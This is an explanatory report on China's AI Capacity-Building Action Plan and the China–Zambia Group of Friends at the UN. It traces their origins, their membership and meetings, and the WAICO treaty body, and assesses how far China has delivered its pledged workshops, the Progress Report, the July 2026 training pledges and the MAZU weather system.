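# The China–Zambia Group of Friends on AI Capacity-building and China's AI Capacity-Building Action Plan

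## What are the Group of Friends and the Action Plan, and where did they come from?

China's AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All (the Action Plan) is a government document that sets out five goals for bringing artificial intelligence (AI) to developing countries and ten actions China offers to take towards them. The Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-building (the Group of Friends) is an informal circle of United Nations member states that supports the same work. China and Zambia co-chair it and first convened it in December 2024. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, announced the plan and proposed the Group in the same speech in New York on 25 September 2024, and presented both as ways to carry out a UN General Assembly resolution of that July. Neither is a treaty or legally binding.

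### Capacity-building, the AI divide and "friends"

Capacity-building is the UN's term for helping a country gain the skills, infrastructure, data and institutions it needs to use, develop and govern a technology itself. In AI, the term can mean anything from a week-long course for civil servants to a data centre, so a promise of "capacity-building" means little without details of what will be provided. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, told the state-run Global Times that capacity-building includes the ability to keep AI safe as well as the ability to develop it (*China announces AI capacity-building action plan*, 2024).

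The AI divide is the gap between countries that can build and use AI and those that cannot. In *Deputy Secretary-General's message to the High-Level Meeting on International Cooperation*, UN Deputy Secretary-General Amina Mohammed described AI capacity as concentrated in a handful of companies "and even fewer countries". The UN Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) warns that without deliberate help, many countries may end up merely consuming technology that others design, or supplying resources for it.

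A "group of friends" is a loose coalition of UN member states around one subject. States join voluntarily, and the group cannot bind its members or anyone else. The form began in peace mediation. According to the Universal Rights Group's *What are friends for*, the first such group, made up of Colombia, Mexico, Spain and Venezuela, supported the Secretary-General's effort to end the civil war in El Salvador between 1990 and 1992. The aim was to involve states that cared about the conflict but had no great-power stake in it. Later groups turned to advocacy, on subjects from water to the safety of journalists. They hold events on the margins of UN sessions, issue joint statements and lobby for resolutions.

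Many Groups of Friends then become less active. The Universal Rights Group noticed that news of their meetings tends to dwindle, and suggested that a narrow aim and a fixed end date help. The China–Zambia group has neither, but it was still meeting in May 2026, as CNIPA, China's patent office, reported in *China Calls for Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI*. Unlike the El Salvador model, it has a permanent member of the Security Council as co-chair. China used the format again in December 2025, when another group was launched with nearly 40 founding members, as China Daily's Minlu Zhang (2025) reported in *The Group of Friends of Global Governance established at the UN*.

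### From Xi's initiative to the meeting in New York

China dates its diplomacy on the subject from October 2023, when President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, the summit of China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's UN ambassador at the time, Zhang Jun (2023), sent the text to the Secretary-General in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*. The text outlines most of what came later. In it, China said that every country, whatever its size or political system, should have the same right to build and use AI, and that developing countries should receive assistance and have more say in governing it. China also opposed both "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain.

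The United States moved first in the General Assembly, which on 21 March 2024 adopted without a vote a US-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, its first on the technology. China was among the 123 co-sponsors, though it joined only at the last minute, according to Bloomberg News' *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024). A legal commentary, *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), notes that the text set out goals and principles but created no rules and no process for drafting any. It also notes that the text already called for closing the AI divide, and for more capacity-building, funding and technology transfer to that end, a point that Chinese accounts tend to omit. China then took up this part of the agreed text in a separate resolution.

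That was Resolution 78/311, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), adopted on 1 July 2024, again without a vote. It deals only with AI outside the military domain. In it the Assembly resolves to bridge the AI divide and encourages states, above all developed ones, to step up:

- training, technical assistance and exchanges on policy
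- joint research laboratories and capacity-building centres
- transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves the owner of the technology free to refuse

Nearly all of the resolution's operative verbs are "encourages" or "calls upon". The Assembly set only one firm task, asking the Secretary-General for a report on the particular difficulties of developing countries.

Wang later put the number of co-sponsors at 143, but the UN General Assembly's own sponsor record for the draft lists 142 after duplicates are removed. Zambia is among the 28 original sponsors. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan signed on later. India, Mexico and Argentina are not on the list, although none of them forced a vote.

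Despite the resolution's broad support, Bloomberg News called it "largely symbolic" and thought it mattered mainly as a move in the rivalry between Beijing and Washington. The two countries did cooperate on it, but the limits of that cooperation showed the day it was adopted. China's ambassador Fu Cong praised the American role and called the two resolutions complementary, as ABC News reported in *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. Fu then attacked a rule that the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and chips. The new resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, and in Fu's view the American measures did not foster one. The clause reads like standard development language, but from the start China also used it to argue against US restrictions.

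In September 2024, China held its first AI Capacity-Building Workshop in Shanghai. *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (Wang, 2024) reports that the Chinese government and the UN Secretariat co-hosted it and that nearly 40 countries took part.

Wang gave that account at a meeting at UN headquarters on 25 September 2024, during the Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. China and Zambia hosted the meeting, and Mohammed's message confirms this from the UN side by thanking both governments for organising it. Serbia's president, Aleksandar Vučić, attended, as did the Indonesian minister Luhut Binsar Pandjaitan and Zambia's technology minister, Felix Mutati. The only source for the size of the audience is the Chinese readout, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Attends the High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building* (2024). It gives a combined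 figure of "more than 80 countries and international organizations", which does not show how many governments came.

Other schemes were also on offer that week. Mohammed used the occasion to recommend the Global Digital Compact, which UN members had just agreed, and to list proposals from the Secretary-General's advisory body, including a network of AI training centres and a global fund for AI. Those would have run through the UN, whereas China is to carry out its own Action Plan with whichever partners take up the offer.

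### The principles in Wang's speech

Before announcing the plan, Wang laid out three principles for governing AI worldwide, the first of which was balance. Wang listed capacity-building beside ethics, safety and standards as part of AI governance and rejected a "biased or selective approach". Read with the rest of the speech, this seems to mean that international talks should address development alongside the risks of AI rather than postpone it.

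Wang next called for openness. He said countries should "not erect walls, decouple or discriminate", where decoupling means cutting trade and technology ties between economies, and that AI must not become a tool for maintaining hegemony. He named no country, but he was very likely referring to the United States. The newsletter Geopolitechs pointed out in *Chinese Foreign Minister at UN* that the United States had by then put export controls and investment restrictions on Chinese AI. Fu had also criticised Washington by name in July.

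The third principle is multilateralism, by which Wang meant a governance mechanism inside the UN in which every country takes part on equal terms. The alternatives at the time came from smaller groups of countries. The G7 countries had welcomed a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023, and 28 states and the European Union had endorsed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park in Britain a month later. China was invited to Bletchley, so the two camps were never fully separate. Wang added that judging by one's own values alone would only create division. Geopolitechs translated the Chinese more sharply, as a warning against making those values the "sole criterion", and based its headline on that warning.

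The speech is less clear about what would replace a single set of values. Resolution 78/311, which China tabled, does set a common standard that AI systems should be designed and used with full respect for human rights and international law. The Action Plan promises to implement that resolution "fully", but the plan does not contain the words "human rights". Its closest language is a reference to the digital and AI rights of women and children, along with commitments against racism and discrimination. Supporters and critics of China's approach interpret these principles very differently.

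### What the Action Plan commits China to

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the official English text, *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (2024), on 27 September 2024, and Geopolitechs reproduces it in full. The text is a few pages long at most and has two parts.

The first half of the plan sets out the five goals. The first, on infrastructure, is to help the Global South "truly access AI" and keep up with it. The second is to use AI in existing sectors such as manufacturing and farming, for which the plan borrows the Chinese policy label "AI Plus". The third is to improve AI literacy and train specialists. The fourth concerns data. It covers lawful flows across borders, privacy and more diverse datasets, but China proposes only to "explore the possibility" of a global platform for sharing data. The fifth is safety, where the plan supports common risk-assessment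 methods under the UN that take the interests of developing countries into account.

The second half lists China's own actions. In the order of the text, China offers to:

1. develop AI infrastructure and build joint laboratories with other countries;
2. cooperate on AI models and their use in poverty reduction, health care, agriculture, education and manufacturing, and on AI supply chains;
3. work with others on AI for green development, climate change and biodiversity;
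4. establish an international platform for cooperation on AI capacity-building, while Chinese companies share their practices and help build open-source communities;
5. hold short and medium-term training programmes and share teaching resources;
6. strengthen help with human resources, including 10 workshops and seminars by the end of 2025;
7. spread AI literacy among the public, with particular attention to the digital rights of women and children;
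8. develop language and data resources, and act against racial, algorithmic and cultural discrimination;
9. improve data infrastructure and promote fair use of global data;
10. coordinate AI strategies and share methods of testing, certifying and regulating AI.

Nine of the ten items open by saying that China, or the Chinese government, "is ready to" do something. The phrase expresses willingness to act if a partner comes forward, and such a commitment is nearly impossible to break, since nobody can show afterwards that China was not ready. Only the fifth item opens with a plain "will hold", and it has no number attached. The sixth opens with the usual phrase but then commits the government to the 10 workshops and seminars, the only promise in the document with both a quantity and a deadline. The government would hold these ten "building on" the first workshop, and it is unclear whether the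 first one counts towards the total.

Both of the firmer items are about teaching people. The plan offers only statements of readiness on laboratories, computing infrastructure and models, which cost far more and are harder for the Global South to get by other means. Chinese officials made the plan sound firmer than it is when they presented it. Wang told the meeting that China "will take 10 major actions", and the Foreign Ministry's spokesperson, Lin Jian, described the plan in the same way the next day, according to the Global Times.

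The action plan has no budget, and its only mention of money is an appeal to "all parties" to invest more in AI capacity-building. It does not list recipient countries or criteria for choosing them, make any Chinese ministry or agency responsible for a given action, or require China to report on progress to the UN or anyone else. These omissions are not unusual for a foreign minister's announcement during the Assembly's busiest week, and a government can deliver a good deal without writing it down first. But apart from the ten workshops, the text gives outsiders little to measure delivery against.

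The plan has a UN document number because China had it circulated there, not because the UN adopted it. *Letter dated 15 October 2024 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Fu, 2024) asked the Secretary-General to circulate the plan to the General Assembly and described it as drawn up by China to follow up on Resolution 78/311. Any member state can make such a request, and circulation doesn't imply that the others approve.

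The Action Plan is also easy to confuse with the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in July 2025. The 2024 Action Plan lists what China itself offers to do, while the 2025 document is a 13-point appeal to all governments, companies and institutions on AI governance as a whole, with capacity-building as its twelfth point.

China proposed the Group of Friends in one sentence near the end of Wang's speech, to help implement the resolution and the plan, and welcomed all countries to join. The Group does not appear in the Action Plan. Wang set no conditions for joining, gave the Group no programme of work, and did not yet mention Zambia as a co-chair.

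## Who belongs to the Group of Friends, and what does it do?

China and Zambia, the co-chairs, are the only certain members of the Group of Friends. Neither government appears to have published a list of members or terms of reference setting out the Group's purpose, its rules and how a state joins. Official accounts give the number of countries that attended each meeting, but attendance is weaker evidence of membership because a UN mission can send a diplomat to listen without its government supporting the Group.

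The difference between attending a meeting and joining the group matters most for Western countries. China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation* listed the United States, the United Kingdom and France among the attendees of the first meeting, along with Russia, Egypt, Brazil and Pakistan. The newspaper did not report that any of them had joined.

Some governments have welcomed the Group in writing, though this does not show that they joined it. In September 2025 the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic bloc that includes China and Russia, issued a leaders' declaration on AI. The translation in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* opens by naming nine states, including Iran, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. According to an excerpt from gmt8press (2025), the member states welcomed the establishment of the Group.

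China does announce membership figures for other bodies, among them the similarly named but separate Group of Friends of Global Governance.

### The meetings

The Group first met at UN headquarters in New York on 3 December 2024 (United Nations, 2024). *China strives to facilitate global sharing of benefits from AI development*, a People's Daily article (He, 2024), treats this meeting as the Group's official establishment. According to the description in UN Web TV's *The first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation*, the meeting followed up on Resolution 78/311 and the Global Digital Compact, which UN members agreed, and on the Action Plan, which China wrote alone.

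The second was a side event of the UN's 2025 forum on science, technology and innovation, scheduled for 75 minutes. The organisers' summary on the UN website, *From Divide to Synergy* (2025), counts over 100 attendees from governments, UN agencies, universities, business and civil society. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the national umbrella body for China's scientific societies, co-organised the event. CAST's *UN Hosts Meeting on AI Capacity-Building Cooperation* (2025) adds that the speakers included the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica and the deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms. CGTN's *AI capacity-building event hosted by China and Zambia at UN* (2025) again lists France and Russia among those present.

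The main account of the third meeting, held in May 2026, also comes from CAST, in *Special Meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* (2026). A second Chinese account, Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026), has the same attendance figures.

| Date | Theme | Hosts | Reported attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2024 | Launch of the Group | China and Zambia | China Daily: "more than 80 other countries" |
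| 6 May 2025 | "From Divide to Synergy: Global Cooperation Frameworks for AI Capacity-Building" | China, Zambia and CAST | CGTN: more than 70 countries, plus international organisations. CAST: over 100 people from more than 70 countries and international organisations |
| 5 May 2026 | Talks on AI in engineering, deep-space computing and disaster prevention | China and Zambia, with support from CAST | CAST: over 120 people from more than 50 countries and international organisations |

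The counts alone do not show a trend. The 2024 figure covers only countries, while the 2026 figure combines countries and organisations, so the number of countries in 2026 may have been below 50. Chinese accounts for 2025 use both wordings. The occasions also differed, and a launch and a side event at a busy UN forum are likely to attract diplomats who would skip an ordinary meeting. Meanwhile, the reported number of people rose between 2025 and 2026. All these figures come from Chinese state media or the organisers, and there seems to be no public attendance sheet to check them against.

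There may have been a fourth meeting. Fu (2026), in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, told the May 2026 gathering that the Group had convened "four open meetings" in the two years since its establishment, though the Group was then 17 months old. Fu may have been counting from September 2024 and including the high-level meeting at which Wang proposed the Group. Or one meeting may have gone almost unreported. A United Nations listing describes a session of the Group on practical experience with AI capacity-building, but it is unclear whether this was a separate event or one of the three in the table.

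### How the Group works

The ambassadors of the two co-chairs run the Group through their missions in New York. China supplies most of the other people named in published accounts. CAST's international department supported the 2026 meeting, and Chen Jiachang, a Chinese vice-minister of science and technology, spoke there. The five experts CAST named as presenters in 2025 and 2026 are all Chinese scientists or engineers. Their subjects included deep-space computing and AI in the oil industry, which are not closely related to what a ministry needs when writing its first AI policy. Fudan University says there were also foreign experts in 2026 but does not name them.

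In April 2025 China and Zambia, on behalf of the Group, sent a questionnaire to the wider UN membership and international organisations asking what they expected of the Group. In *Opening Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, delivered at the side event the following month, Fu (2025) said that "a lot of feedback" had come in and that, based on it, China would hold regular Group activities for exchanging policy, sharing knowledge and cooperating in practice.

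Fu did not say how many governments had answered or what they had asked for, and neither co-chair seems to have published the results since. He also set no schedule for the regular activities, and the next meeting with a clear date came a year later. Without the governments' answers, outsiders cannot tell whether that meeting's programme reflects what developing countries requested or what the Chinese organisers had to offer.

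The Group does not appear to have issued any decision, joint statement or work plan of its own, although other groups of friends commonly issue joint statements. The closest equivalent is a list of five "key recommendations" in the organisers' summary of the 2025 event. The first, on fairness and the right of developing countries to use AI "on an equal footing", repeats a sentence from Fu's opening remarks almost word for word. The second, on "more practical exchanges and cooperation", comes from the same speech. The list contains no deadlines or tasks for any government or agency, and there is no sign that the participants adopted it.

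It is less clear whether the Group has projects of its own. In 2026 Fu credited it with three training workshops in China, but a year earlier he had mentioned two such seminars, in Beijing and Shanghai, as examples of what China was doing. China held the first Shanghai workshop before the Group existed. The Group is more clearly linked to a regional workshop for Africa and the Asia-Pacific, which Fu announced for the end of May 2026 in Zhejiang province. The Group's partner for that workshop was UN DESA, the economic and social affairs department of the UN Secretariat.

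Japan's equivalent is better documented. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which began in May 2024, supports the G7's work on AI governance, and it too is voluntary. It lists its members on a page called *Supporters* (2025). By March 2026 it had 66 member countries and regions, 34 of which took part in a meeting in Tokyo that month, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. At that meeting the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) announced an action plan for the coming year that lists who leads each project. For example, the World Bank and the Japanese ministry lead AI Academy courses for members. The plan is not binding, and several of the company entries only describe existing work.

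### Zambia as co-chair

Zambia has sent officials of different ranks over time. Its technology minister, Felix Mutati, attended the September 2024 meeting, and the finance ministry represented the country at the launch that December. China Daily names the speaker at the launch as Emmanuel Pamu, permanent secretary for budget and economic affairs, while Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends* names Prudence Kaoma, an acting permanent secretary in the same ministry. Both report similar remarks about closing the AI divide and supporting the UN's role in governing AI, so this was probably one speech, attributed to the wrong person in one account. Since 2025 Zambia's ambassador to the UN, Chola Milambo, has represented the country. Milambo stressed genuine partnership in 2025, and in 2026 stressed that AI should serve the development priorities of the Global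 South.

None of these officials is on record explaining why Zambia took the co-chair, and China's published statements do not explain why it chose Zambia. Zambia had already sponsored Resolution 78/311 and co-hosted the September meeting. Its dealings with China on AI have since grown. Whitehead (2026) reported in *Zambian Officials Set Sovereignty Conditions While Deepening AI Cooperation With China* that the two governments opened talks in August 2026 on infrastructure, skills and locally adapted applications. The headline suggests that Zambian officials did not simply accept what China offered. But these talks came nearly two years after Zambia became co-chair, so they cannot show what it expected in 2024.

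There is also little public information about how the two co-chairs divide the work. They sent the questionnaire jointly, but Fu said that "China" would hold the activities to follow. The three meetings with known dates took place in New York, and the workshops took place in China. There is no public account of a Group event in Zambia, or of one that a Zambian institution designed.

### WAICO, the organisation with a treaty

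Zambia has also signed up to a more formal Chinese project, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) notes that a year then passed without any country formally announcing that it would join. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The official account of the ceremony, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as independent, so it is not part of the UN, though Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

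Lingua Sinica's *AI Engagement Activity* names all 29 original signatories:

- **Asia:** Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan
- **Africa:** Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia
- **Latin America:** Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela
- **Europe:** Belarus, Russia, Serbia

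Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November the group had 38 founding members, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters from Xinhua and other outlets. Brilliant Habeenzu, permanent secretary at Zambia's technology ministry, called Zambia a founding member in an interview with Ding Tianyi (2026) of the Chinese state outlet CRI Online.

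Unlike the Group, WAICO requires a government to commit itself. The 37 countries that had signed by August included none of the three Western powers that China Daily listed at the Group's launch. Egypt, which attended the launch, had not signed either, nor had Spain and Costa Rica, whose ambassadors spoke in 2025. However, some signatories also engage with other groups. Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos and Malaysia all sent ministers to the Hiroshima group's meeting in Tokyo four months before they signed.

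WAICO also has decision-making rules, which the Group seems to lack. A Council of member states makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, explains that at least two-thirds of the members must be present and that the Council must first try to reach consensus. If it fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and if all 26 voted, 18 votes would be enough.

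The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. Magliveras sees a potential problem in this, since WAICO could start work with three members while the other signatories are still deciding. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026. Guo said that China was the first to ratify and that the organisation was still in preparation. It then needed two more ratifications before it could legally exist.

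The Group of Friends and WAICO have overlapping purposes. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an overview from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, puts capacity-building first among WAICO's three work priorities, ahead of matching countries' needs with suppliers and supporting the UN. Guo also said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. Neither the overview nor the Foreign Ministry's account of the signing mentions the Group. Both of the Group's co-chairs are founding members of WAICO, but neither has said publicly whether the Group will contribute to WAICO's work, continue separately in New York or be replaced by WAICO.

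## How much of what China pledged has been delivered?

China has run AI courses for officials from dozens of developing countries, but public sources do not show whether it had run ten by the end of 2025, as the Action Plan promised. There is even less evidence on the more expensive items, such as laboratories and computing infrastructure. China released a Progress Report in October 2026, but the press summaries of it contain no figures.

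### The numbered workshops

The AI Capacity-Building Workshop, a series run by China's foreign ministry, is the best-documented part of the plan. Four courses had taken place by autumn 2026.

| Course | Dates | Place | Reported attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Early September 2024 | Shanghai | Nearly 40 countries |
| Second | 12–17 May 2025 | Tsinghua University, Beijing | 37 people from 35 developing countries (other counts differ slightly) |
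| Third | Six days from 20 October 2025 | East China Normal University, Shanghai | 20 countries or slightly more |
| Fourth | 7–12 September 2026 | Peking University, Beijing | More than 30 countries |

The workshop programmes are similar. Vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu spoke at the opening of the first two workshops. In *Enhancing AI Capacity Building and Promoting Fair and Inclusive Global AI Governance*, Ma (2024) promised the first group expert lectures on the technology, its industrial uses and its governance, followed by seminars, site visits and talks with business leaders. In *Developing AI for Good and for All*, Ma (2025) described the second group's visits to AI companies to see products for education, travel and health care, and added that the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies had sent experts for the whole course. Xue Lan, who directs Tsinghua's institute for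 the international governance of AI, gave the keynote lecture, according to Tsinghua University's *The Second Workshop on AI Capacity Building held*.

Participants in the third course visited robotics centres, universities and medical institutions, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (2025). *AI for all* (Bi, 2025) lists Indonesia, Pakistan, Egypt, Zambia, Brazil and Kazakhstan among the countries represented. The fourth course also combined discussion with visits, according to a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai based on foreign ministry information. None of these accounts mentions practical exercises, a final assessment or any follow-up after participants went home.

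Sources differ on attendance at the second course. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2025) gives nearly 40 countries and regional organisations, while CGTN's *Foreign officials impressed by China's AI advances at Beijing workshop* (2025) gives 34 countries and international organisations, including the African Union and the South-East Asian bloc ASEAN. China Daily counted 37 representatives of 35 developing countries. The differences are small and probably reflect how each source counted the regional bodies.

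China Daily's figure is the most useful because it gives the number of people as well as countries, which works out to about one official per country. An official who has spent six days in Beijing can bring home contacts and a sense of what is possible, but is unlikely to change much in a ministry where nobody else has had the training.

The third course involved fewer countries. *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the number as more than 20, while Shanghai's city government gives it as 20. The fourth course came eleven months later.

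### Were there ten courses by the end of 2025?

On its own, the numbered series accounts for only two or three of the ten pledged. Three of its courses took place before the deadline, but the first came three weeks before Wang announced the plan and may not count. Ahmed Saleh, an Egyptian foreign ministry official at the October 2025 course, also counted "three workshops already", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government. Fu mentioned three in remarks to the Group of Friends in May 2026, after the deadline.

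China did not limit its promise to this series, however. It pledged "workshops and seminars", and the foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian spoke of "10 sessions of AI seminars", with priority for developing countries, in a report carried by the Chinese web portal NetEase. Other courses could therefore count, and there is good evidence of at least one. Fu said on 6 May 2025 that China had held two seminars, in Beijing and Shanghai, for more than 180 participants from over 40 countries. The Shanghai seminar was presumably the first numbered workshop. The Beijing seminar, which no public account seems to describe, must have been a separate event, because the second workshop did not open there until 12 May. The two seminars averaged more than 90 participants, well over twice the number at the second workshop.

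Another candidate is an AI training programme that the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, ran in June 2025 with the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body. China Daily reported that participants discussed regulation, data security and ethics. It is doubtful whether the programme should count towards China's pledges, because the World Internet Conference is formally an international organisation with companies among its founders, and no official appears to have described the programme as part of the Action Plan.

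Adding both to the three numbered workshops gives five courses, half of what China promised.

The true total may well be higher, because several Chinese ministries train foreign officials and don't always publicise it widely. In April 2026, the science ministry hosted a two-week course in Shanghai on AI capacity-building for 21 participants from 12 developing countries, according to CGAIG (2026), a centre at Fudan University. That course came too late for the deadline, as did the UN workshop for Africa and the Asia-Pacific that Fu had announced for Zhejiang province. The United Nations' *Opening Remarks at Capacity Building Workshop* confirms China's part in that workshop, thanking the Chinese government, the province and Zhejiang University for their support. If ministries ran similar courses in 2025, China could easily have reached ten.

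Neither a list of the ten courses nor an official statement that China held them seems to be public. This is a little surprising, since Chinese officials have had several occasions to announce them and usually publicise much smaller achievements. Their silence is weak evidence that China missed the target. For now, outsiders cannot check whether China kept the most specific promise in its plan, although publishing the date and place of each course would settle the matter.

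### The Progress Report

Such a list would most naturally appear in the *Progress Report on the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All*. China released the report at the Global Governance Forum, held from 23 to 25 October 2026 in Xiongan, a new city south of Beijing. The forum drew nearly 400 people from more than 90 countries and organisations (Hu, 2026, *Global Governance Forum concludes in Xiong'an New Area*).

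The report's full text does not appear to have circulated widely, and what is publicly known about it comes from summaries. The longest, from the state news agency China News Service, carries spokesperson Guo Jiakun's answer about the report on 26 October. Guo said that it reviewed two years of results, practical experience and "vivid cases". By his account, it argues that access to technology is the starting point, independent development is the goal, and cooperation should follow demand and rely on open source. Xinhua's shorter English version, *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026), leaves out this argument.

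Neither account gives any figures or names a project or recipient country, so they cannot be used to measure progress on the plan's five goals. Guo said the report calls for a joint effort to supply "models, data, talent" and other elements of AI. He did not name computing power among them, although infrastructure was the plan's first goal, but he may only have been giving examples.

China deserves some credit for producing a report, since the Action Plan did not require one. But the report is a government's assessment of its own programme, and until the figures and cases are easy to find, it adds little to what officials had already said.

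### The pledges of July 2026

By the time the report came out, China had made a second and more concrete set of promises. President Xi Jinping announced them on 17 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. They are not part of the 2024 plan, and delivery on one should not count as delivery on the other. As listed in Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026), China will:

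- provide developing countries with 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years
- develop centres for cooperation on AI applications with six groupings: the African Union, the Arab League, ASEAN, BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO) and CELAC, the bloc of Latin American and Caribbean countries
- help 30 countries use MAZU, a weather-warning system that relies on AI

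These three promises are easier to check than most of the 2024 text because each has a number or a named partner. The deadlines are less clear. Xinhua's English report applies the five-year deadline only to the training places, whereas a Chinese-language Xinhua commentary begins a sentence covering all three promises with "over the next five years". Neither gives a budget or names the 30 countries.

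Five thousand places over five years is 1,000 a year. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, has 134 members, so an even split would give each seven or eight places a year. That could be a real help to a small island state with a handful of officials working on technology, but it is very few for a country as large as Nigeria or Indonesia.

The total is nonetheless large compared with what the workshops have delivered so far. If each course were the size of the second workshop, which had 37 people, China would have to run about 27 courses a year to fill 1,000 places, or one every two weeks. It ran four numbered workshops in the two years from September 2024. China will therefore have to hold far bigger courses, move some of them online or count training by many other ministries and institutions. If it counts other bodies' training, outsiders will again need to know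 what qualifies, as with the ten courses.

China has already begun counting towards the 5,000 places it pledged. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said on 8 September 2026 that the workshop then under way at Peking University was a prompt first step, Xinhua reported. A "place" can therefore mean six days of lectures and visits. An official who attends two courses would presumably fill two places, and Saleh spoke in October 2025 of an earlier visit that May, the month of the second workshop.

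At least one of the application centres already exists. Hu quotes Pan Jingyu as director of the China-SCO Countries AI Application Cooperation Center, though Pan spoke about AI governance and security in general, not the centre's work.

### MAZU in Djibouti

MAZU is the only pledge of July 2026 with a reported delivery. According to the Xinhua commentary, China formally handed over "MAZU Djibouti 2.0" to Djibouti during the Shanghai conference that month. The commentary presents the handover as proof that China keeps its word.

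The version number, 2.0, suggests that Djibouti already had an earlier version. If so, the project began before Xi's pledge, and it is unclear whether Djibouti is one of the 30 countries. The commentary does not specify what China supplied, which could be anything from access to a website to a system with its own computers, weather sensors and trained staff. It also omits which Djiboutian agency runs the system and who pays for its upkeep. It reports no results, which is understandable for the new version because the commentary appeared within days of the handover, but an earlier version, if Djibouti used one, should have left some record.

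A warning system is among the easiest of China's offers to evaluate. Djibouti's weather service could compare the warnings with the storms and floods that occurred, and record how many hours of notice people had, how many floods came without a warning and how many warnings were false alarms. The country has gained capacity if local forecasters can adjust the system to their own terrain and keep it running after the Chinese engineers leave. Otherwise, it has a useful service that depends on its supplier.

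### What would count as capacity gained

In November 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN expert body, issued a brief on AI capacity-building. Its central point, as summarised in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, is that "compute, models and training numbers tell only part of the story". Whether a country can use AI for its own ends also depends on expertise, relevant data, effective institutions and the ability to evaluate and govern the systems it uses. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had made a similar point about the Panel's first report that July, saying in a statement published by the UN that the benefits of AI "land where institutions, skills and data already exist".

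This raises doubts about a pledge expressed in training places, but not about China's programme as a whole. The Panel also found that countries can build AI capacity in several ways without developing the most advanced models themselves, and that applications designed for one task have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. A weather-warning system is one such application.

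Chinese officials use much the same language. At the opening of the fourth workshop, Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin said the key to capacity-building was helping developing countries acquire the basic abilities to develop on their own, rather than one-sided giving, Yicai reported. He added that governments also need to become better at governing AI. By this standard too, course attendance is a poor measure of success.

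The Secretary-General's 2025 report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, provides a more detailed yardstick. It sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" at tier 0 to "AI developers" at tier 4. Countries at tier 0 have unreliable power and internet connections, few experts and little usable data. To reach tier 1, they need a minimum of computing, data and skills, and the ability to reuse models that others have trained. They also need a national strategy with a phased plan and a national AI centre to coordinate the work.

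The courses are well suited to one part of this need, helping governments write national AI strategies. According to the financing report, 59 per cent of UN member states (about 114 countries) had no such strategy in 2024, including 84 per cent of the least developed countries. The Secretary-General identifies training for public leaders and institutions as a way to close that gap, and a week with regulators and researchers could help an official who has to draft a first strategy.

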